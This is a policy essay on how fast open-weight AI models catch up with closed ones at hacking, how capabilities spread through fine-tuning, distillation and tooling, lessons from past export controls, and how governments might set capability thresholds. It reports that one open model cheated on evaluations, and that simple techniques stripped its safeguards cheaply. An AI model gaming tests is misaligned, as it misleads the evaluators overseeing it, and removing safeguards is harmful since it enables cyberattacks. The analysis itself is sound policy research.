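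AISLE then ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. The team reviewed the best 30 or 40 with the help of stronger coding assistants, and several were real, previously unreported bugs. The computing cost less than $100 in total. But the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had discovered earlier in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and some were not found by any model.

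AISLE and Semgrep both sell systems built around models, so both profit if customers believe the system matters more than the model. I still trust the narrow result, because they published their test materials and partly disagree with each other. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reaches a similar conclusion from tests of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on five software projects. In April, public models could find flaws if someone had built a decent search process around them.

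To build its FreeBSD exploit, Mythos Preview had to deliver more data than the flaw allowed at once, so it spread the delivery over 15 requests. AISLE described the obstacle to its small models and asked what they would do. None of them thought of that solution. Several suggested other approaches that looked plausible, but AISLE never ran them.

### How many months behind are open-weight models?

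Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored as well. This can make the gap sound smaller than it is. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind the closed GPT-5.4, whose score of 51 on a general index it matched. Fable 5 had already scored 60.

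| Who measured | Open-weight model | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
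| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The most detailed cyber figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from beginner exercises to problems that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

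AISI also tested the models on attacking simulated company networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks, and because a model can stall either from lacking a hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results don't show how any of these models would do against a well-guarded company.

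The American testing body, CAISI, also rated GLM-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber, but judged its overall ability to be further behind, at the level of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, about eight months behind, using tests of cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers could not have seen the questions in two of those tests.

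The measured lag of open models seems to depend a good deal on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and open models may have gained more from this. The shorter lags in the table could therefore understate how far behind open models are.

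It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI estimated that they were six to ten months behind on cyber for most of 2025, and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was at the upper end of that later range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed the gap in general ability at around three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, reported that it had widened slightly since then.

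This kind of measurement is much rarer in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Neither that finding nor a lag measured on hacking tasks shows how useful the model's answers would be to someone making a weapon. The best evidence on dangerous biological ability in open models is OpenAI's 2025 fine-tuning study, described below.

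If the lag of four to seven months applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an open model of similar hacking ability would arrive between October 2026 and early January 2027. AISI warns against relying on this kind of projection because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and open developers may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

### How an ability reappears

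**Fine-tuning.** Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated a well-funded attacker by training gpt-oss-120b on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions. Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had released nearly four months earlier and rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI used the study in deciding to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but few developers have tested their own models this aggressively.

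That result depended on the model OpenAI started from. A year later, Z.ai got far more out of further training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that, according to the company, all the improvement came from later training. On Anthropic's test of 100 tasks that require taking full control of a program, GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). Z.ai is a large laboratory that put serious effort into the training, so the result doesn't mean that a hobbyist could do the same. But it does show that a base model can be online for two months and seem harmless on a test when it needs only further training to develop a dangerous capability.

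Removing safeguards is much easier. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it.

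The clearest measured result of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is in mathematics. In its 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek reports training a much smaller Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. The small model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored 47.0%.

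For hacking, the evidence is mostly indirect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers that losing all access to distillation would increase their lag behind the best American models from between three and six months to nine months. It also reports that Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The estimate is second-hand and nobody has tested it. If it is roughly right, open models' lag is short partly because of distillation from closed models, and the developers of closed models can lengthen it by blocking distillation.

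**Tools and agent software.** GPT-5.4 was tested in both FreeBSD experiments. It succeeded in two of eight attempts with Semgrep's plain request to find the vulnerability in the file, and in three of three inside AISLE's scanner. There were few attempts, and the two companies scored success differently, but the model's weights were the same. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's sudden success at finding bugs in its Firefox browser both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering out noise.

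**More computing at the time of use.** A model can also try more approaches or reason for longer if someone pays for the extra computing. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by how long their tasks take a human expert. Ten professional hackers helped to calibrate those times, according to Jack Clark's AI newsletter, *Import AI 452*. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, though some of that gain probably came just from having a second try. The study put GLM-5, an earlier open model from Z.ai, 5.7 months behind.

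Repeated attempts help open models in particular, because they are cheap to run. In AISI's network tests, one long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But repetition only helps with tasks the model sometimes gets right, and DeepSeek's model did poorly on those networks.

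*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds compression to this list, since developers can fit abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that this takes a year or less. Developers can use all of these methods after the original training run, so a government that monitors only new, large training runs will miss some of the resulting abilities.

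### What only the newest models can do

Soon after the June order, Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard and the University of Toronto, argued that cheap open models could already match Mythos and Fable "with more sophisticated prompting", but this overstated what open models could do at the time. The Wired story *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* also quotes him predicting that other models would match the creativity and persistence of Mythos and Fable within months, with open ones taking slightly longer.

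The best evidence against the claim that older, open or fine-tuned models can do the same things as the most capable models comes from ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. In July the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment found that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight candidate, never reached that stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

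Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven of ten. The best closed models were therefore more reliable on this task, which matters to an attacker, but an open model could occasionally complete it.

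Within months of Mythos Preview's announcement, another model could also achieve code execution. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, its head of security testing, Logan Graham, told Wired that people should prepare for such abilities to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months". Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk summarises, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells a competing product and has long argued for stronger safeguards, but outside testers have also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could take a security fix that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, work out the underlying flaw and build a web page that reads files from a visitor's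 computer. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The security company Irregular gave a less favorable assessment. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model carried out some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A success rate that includes cheating overstates how well a model can attack a real target, where there is no answer to look up.

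GLM-5.3's results also depend on which skill the test measures. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) cites Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's July model, on CyberGym. That benchmark tests work on known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench. Fable 5's filters may have lowered its CyberGym score, but the pattern fits the FreeBSD experiments, in which small models could find a flaw but failed to invent the attack.

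GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, then five months old. It built complete exploits in 12% of its attempts, while the best models in the July assessment achieved code execution on almost half of the same 41 tasks. Anthropic and the government testers may have given the models different amounts of time and different tools, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But unless the set-ups differed enormously, the newest closed models were still several times better than any open one at building a complete attack on a browser.

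## What do earlier export controls on dual-use technology show?

The United States has tried several times to protect a technical lead by restricting exports. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, thinks it has never found a reliable way to do so. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column about the June order, he argues that controls that are too loose let adversaries buy things that strengthen their armed forces, while controls that are too tight cut off sales that pay for the next generation of American products and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, whose products then improve. He says the US has faced this problem with night vision equipment, communications satellites, fast computers, encryption, semiconductors and the machines that make them.

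Reinsch doesn't estimate how good the foreign products would have become without American controls. Encryption, fast computers, AI chips and hacking tools are the easiest cases to check because officials had to write exact definitions of what they were restricting and later revised them.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Until the end of 1996 the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, but from 1992 it gave quick approval to exports whose keys had no more than 40 bits. The government was using key length as a proxy for how hard a product was to break. Officials could check key length easily, and the 40-bit threshold applied to any product, whatever its name.

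The US was stricter than its allies on encryption exports. *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005) records that COCOM, the Cold War group through which Western countries coordinated export rules, decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software.

American companies mostly responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. That year the government began letting companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit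 key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government had wanted limits that its own codebreakers could beat, but because the limits were fixed, attackers with much less money could soon beat them too.

Foreign companies were free to sell stronger encryption than American companies could export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). At least 167 of them used strong algorithms with keys well beyond the American limit. The 1999 study counted products, not customers, so it cannot show how many sales American companies lost. But it does show that a foreign bank could buy strong encryption in 1999 without an American licence.

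US export rules restricted encryption software but not printed books, so the makers of the encryption program PGP printed its source code and legally shipped the books to Europe. Volunteers there scanned the pages and published a working international version in 1997. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in May 1999 that the code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

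By then the government was already loosening the controls. At the end of 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and let programmers post open-source encryption code if they told the government where it was. When Schneier and colleagues repeated the survey in 2016, they found 865 products, 546 of them foreign.

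The weakened encryption made for export in the 1990s remained in software after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could still force many websites to use export-grade keys, which put Americans at risk as well as foreigners.

### High-performance computers

The government set its limit for fast computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The strictest ordinary limits applied to about 50 "tier 3" countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. At first, military buyers in these countries needed a licence at a lower speed than civilian buyers did.

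| Date | Licence limit, military buyers (MTOPS) | Licence limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The speed limit for computers exported to military buyers rose 95-fold in six years, doubling about every 11 months. Ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. The limit set in August 2000 lasted five months before President Clinton tripled it.

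International rules changed more slowly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that replaced COCOM, agreed in December 2002 to raise its own limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and the US put that change into its regulations a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a buyer could do with a computer. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) pointed out in *Export Controls* (1998) that it indicates a machine's raw speed, not how well the machine performs a particular task. The limit also applied to each machine separately, and in December 2000 GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because a country could link many uncontrolled computers to exceed the performance limit. In 2006 the government changed its unit from MTOPS to "weighted teraflops"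 (GAO, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006).

Setting different rules for military and civilian buyers also caused problems, because the 1996 policy made exporters work out which kind of buyer they had. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 several fast computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department of proposed sales to such countries, so that officials could decide whether a licence was needed.

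### Foreign availability

Much of the argument over computer exports was about foreign availability, which US law addresses in several places. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states as general policy that unilateral controls are less effective on items widely available from foreign sources. Its section on emerging technologies, which Lutnick cited in June, requires officials to consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology and whether a control would limit its spread. Neither provision forbids controlling something a foreign company already sells.

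Under the more exact test in Commerce's regulations, a foreign item counts if it is comparable in quality, the restricted country can get it, and there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. Even then, the President has been able to keep the control in place for national security reasons. Some rules have their own version of this test. For chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of an application, instead of a presumption of refusal, if a foreign product outside the licence requirement "performs the same function".

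A 1998 defence law required the President to justify each increase in the computer limit to Congress by reporting what other countries could supply and what military uses machines between the old and new limits had. This made the government produce evidence that outsiders could check, and the evidence was often weak. Officials had based the 1996 increase largely on a Stanford University study, but GAO found that the study had no empirical support for its claim that fast computers were too widely available to control. American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. Russia, China and India had built their own fast computers, though apparently of limited ability, and GAO concluded that those countries couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

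So in 1998 the control probably still protected a real lead. Four years later, the Bush administration used the same argument to defend raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. IT World Canada reported that the administration expected machines with 32 Intel processors to become widely available in early 2002, and expected other countries to sell them if the US did not. GAO said that increase was inadequately justified too.

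If officials wait to relax export controls until a foreign rival is selling a comparable machine, American companies have already lost customers. If they relax the controls based on a forecast, they may give up a lead that would have lasted several more years.

An open-weight model automatically passes the quantity test because anyone can copy it. In June, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could reasonably have counted as a comparable foreign product if the concern was the behaviour Amazon reported, but not if the concern was everything Mythos 5 could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would not count because it is American. Foreign availability is therefore a narrower test than marginal risk, which also considers American alternatives.

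### AI chips since 2022

The chip controls began with private letters, including one in August 2022 in which the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in computing speed and in the speed of its connections to other chips. It therefore restricted both named products and a level of capability, but only for one company. A public rule followed about six weeks later and applied to every manufacturer.

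The October 2022 rule restricted chips that reached both of two limits. These were a score of 4,800, which combines the number of operations per second with the size of the numbers the chip handles, and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the chip in China as the A800. It later did much the same to the H100 and called it the H800. Both modified chips did the arithmetic used for AI as fast as the originals. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

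In October 2023 the government dropped the connection-speed test. It kept the score of 4,800 and added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from getting round the rule with many small chips. A lower band of the rule began at a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, complied with a score of 2,368. Nvidia gave the H20 only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but made it about a fifth faster at reading its memory. The limit did not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering questions.

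The 2023 rule also required licences for companies headquartered in China, even when their data centres were elsewhere. Officials felt they had to restate this requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia another letter, requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration let sales resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The published performance limits did not change during those three months, so a manufacturer could not have learned from them what it was allowed to sell.

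The next change, a January 2026 rule, went much further. Officials stopped presuming that they would refuse licences to export chips to China if the chips score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That includes Nvidia's H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. Sellers still need licences, which carry elaborate conditions. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.

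Beijing then restricted imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licences, when Chinese-made chips already dominated the market. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power.

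This looks like the over-control that Reinsch warns about, since a large customer lost interest in the American product and built its own. But American controls were not the only cause, because China had been funding a domestic chip industry for years before 2022. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips and gave Beijing a good reason to require them to.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined score of 12,000,000, or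 roughly 760 H200s. Sites networked to work as one count together, which closes the gap GAO found in the computer controls in 2000. An owner who first serves other customers and later switches to Chinese ones also needs a licence. The rule also formally removes the Biden administration's category for model weights.

It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Over four years, Chinese companies had got round the original limits by buying chips made to fit the rules, buying through offices abroad, and renting chips. The government responded to each method, but only after companies had been using it for some time.

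### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. They were worried about companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" by what it does instead of naming those products. The definition covers software made to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, if it also takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

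The members tried to spare ordinary researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled and restricting the systems for creating, delivering or operating it, along with the technology for developing it. But a security researcher who finds a flaw usually proves it by writing a small program that meets the definition of intrusion software. Explaining to a foreign software company how that program works could therefore count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Defenders need the same explanation as attackers, so the definition gave regulators no way to distinguish between them.

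The control never took effect in the US in this form, because the government published it as a proposal first. The May 2015 draft from BIS would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It drew more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences to keep sharing information about security flaws. That autumn, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan, citing the legal difficulty of complying with the Wassenaar rules. BIS dropped the draft, and the US returned to renegotiate the control with the other Wassenaar members.

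In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and narrowed the software control to tools that command intrusion software. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its own rule in October 2021, with a broad exception for security work. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after members first agreed to control intrusion software.

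The control did little to stop the companies that had prompted it. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence to export to dozens of countries under the new rules in 2015, and revoked it only in 2016, after hackers had published the company's internal files. In 2021 the US targeted a specific company instead. It put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. This required no definition of spyware and did not affect researchers, but a competitor with the same product could keep selling it.

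Biological information now presents a similar difficulty. Export rules cover unpublished information on producing dangerous pathogens such as Nipah virus, and sharing it with a foreign colleague is a "deemed export" even inside the United States. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, point out that companies can break these rules when they test whether their AI models would help someone make a biological weapon, because many of the best testers are foreign. A licence can take a month or more, while developers want to finish their tests in weeks. OpenAI complained to the White House about this in October 2025. Bloomfield and colleagues also see some benefit in the rules, because a developer who may be liable when a public model gives controlled information to a foreigner has a strong reason to test the model before release. They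 propose a narrow exception for approved testers, much like the one that eventually protected security research.

### Which failures come from names, thresholds or intangible goods

None of these controls relied on a product name alone for long. The letters about Nvidia's chips named products but also covered others with similar performance. As far as the published quotations show, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not cover similar models, so Commerce controlled Fable 5 more crudely than it had controlled the H20 a year earlier.

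The chip letters still bound only their recipients, so when the government restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, it had to tell Nvidia's competitor AMD separately that a similar AMD chip needed a licence. The letters were also easy to reverse, since officials could restrict the H20 and later allow it again without publishing a reason.

Speed is one of the main arguments for naming a product, but it counts for less in export law because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the normal requirement to take comments first. The January 2026 chip rule took effect on the day it was published. Officials have also put interim rules into force and corrected them afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. So a government that already knows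 what to measure can publish a threshold through export law almost as fast as it can send a letter.

Thresholds failed in three other ways. Ordinary products came to exceed them, as the computers did. Manufacturers designed products to fall just below them, as Nvidia did. Buyers also combined many permitted items into something more powerful than the forbidden one. Officials can fix the last problem by applying the limit to the combined power of linked machines. They can reduce the other two by revising the limit often, but manufacturers can then design products to fall just below each new limit.

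The intrusion-software control had a different fault. The member states chose a definition that matched the dangerous ability quite well, but defenders need the same ability, so a more accurate measurement wouldn't have helped. The correction depended on who was sharing the information and why, which no threshold measures.

In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Justin Sherman (2026) mostly blames the type of good for the failures of earlier controls, arguing that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have done far worse than controls on physical ones. Encryption strongly supports this, since one legal copy abroad was enough to defeat the controls and customs officers could not stop a file from crossing the Atlantic. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* adds that such goods are hard to define, which was the problem with intrusion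 software.

But controls on physical goods are evaded too. Johnson cites reports that an associate of the Chinese company Megaspeed helped broker deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. Each additional chip has to be smuggled, though, whereas the first person to post PGP abroad made it available to everyone.

### When controls did delay a rival

The strongest cases for export controls involve machines that few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and since 2019 the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced chips of the "7-nanometre" class without them, but outside analysts first confirmed this in 2022, four years after Taiwan's TSMC had started mass production. SMIC was behind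 before the restriction, so the control doesn't account for the whole gap, but it left SMIC with a slower and more expensive process.

The chip controls have also affected AI developers in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. DeepSeek still produced a strong model with Nvidia H800 chips a few months later, so the shortage slowed the company but did not stop it.

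Delaying a country's access to a technology can also create a competitor. In the 1980s, the US refused to sell India one of the most powerful Cray supercomputers. India founded a state research centre to build its own, and the centre finished its first machine in 1991. India went several years without the computer it wanted, but it developed an industry that the US couldn't control through export licences.

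Even the encryption limits partly worked by the government's own standard. Most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, and for most of the 1990s popular American programs gave foreign users weak encryption. A determined buyer could get a strong product elsewhere, so the policy worked best against people who weren't trying to avoid surveillance. Restricting an AI model may likewise have the least effect on skilled attackers if they can download another one.

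### How far the comparison with hosted models goes

A hosted model is easier to control than any of these earlier goods. Anthropic could cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 within hours, whereas Nvidia can't recall an A800 from a data centre in Hangzhou and Netscape couldn't take back an installed browser. Anthropic can also read requests and refuse some of them, so it can distinguish between users by what they ask, which key-length limits and chip scores can't do.

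Unpublished model weights are also harder to reproduce than encryption software was. Foreign programmers in the 1990s could build strong encryption because the mathematics was already in print and a small team could write the software. Nobody outside Anthropic has the weights of Mythos 5, and a competitor would need expensive chips and considerable skill to train a similar model. Weights resemble a lithography machine more than PGP while they stay secret, but once a developer publishes weights of comparable ability, those weights are like PGP in nearly every respect that matters for export control.

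Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that American export rules assume separate transfers of goods or code. They therefore fit a subscription to a model badly. The November chip rule avoids this problem for computing power by attaching conditions to the hardware. The government controls the sale of a chip based on who its owner will later allow to use it, so it does not have to prove that renting out a computer is itself an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. This method works for a data centre in Malaysia full of American chips, but less well for a model running in Virginia, because no chip crosses a border.

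Regulators also have much less time to update controls on AI models. The export limit on computers doubled about every 11 months, and officials still struggled to keep it current. Open models have recently been only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If a control on a model takes as long to correct as the one on intrusion software did, the models it was written for will be several generations old by the time regulators fix it.

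The older thresholds had a large practical advantage over capability thresholds for AI models, because nobody can calculate from a model's design how well it will break into a network. An engineer could calculate a computer's MTOPS or a chip's score from its design before the manufacturer sold any, and anyone else who did the calculation would get the same answer.

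## How can a government measure a capability level?

A government that wants to regulate a dangerous ability has to test for it. Many AI companies already test their own models, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published policies on how they evaluate models for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual method in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer identifies a risk, sets a capability threshold, tests whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. The Forum concedes that cyber thresholds are hard to set and evaluate. A government can use the same method, but its results also have to convince a company that wants to sell the model.

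### From a feared harm to a threshold

"Hacking" is too broad to test. Officials have to decide which attacker, target and result they fear, such as a criminal with little training who shuts down a hospital's network. Anthropic made similar choices when it defined what Fable 5's filters should block. It prohibits help with ransomware, spyware and sabotage of power or water systems, because attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do. It classes writing exploits and breaking into networks as "high-risk dual use". Security professionals do both every day. As with intrusion software, a capability threshold can therefore only identify which models need rules about who may use them.

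The next step is to choose tasks that represent the harm. For hacking, testers can build a network of computers, let the model attack it, and check whether it took control, which is fairly close to a real attack. The choice of task largely determines which models a rule covers. Models that cost a few cents to run can find a flaw in a function that someone has picked out for them, but this summer only a few of the newest models could often build a complete attack on a browser.

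Capability in biology is harder to measure because nobody can ethically ask a volunteer to make a pathogen. Testers instead use substitutes such as written exams and harmless laboratory exercises. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. The exam doesn't cover manual skill, equipment or materials, so o3's score doesn't show that it could run a virology laboratory.

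The tester then tries to get the best performance out of the model, a process researchers call elicitation. The tester gives the model good tools, plenty of computing power and repeated attempts, and sometimes fine-tunes it for the task.

A high score doesn't show how much risk a model adds, so the tester also needs to know how people do without the model. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which small groups of people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a fivefold improvement would mean significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. But each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both were off by that much in opposite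 directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below either limit.

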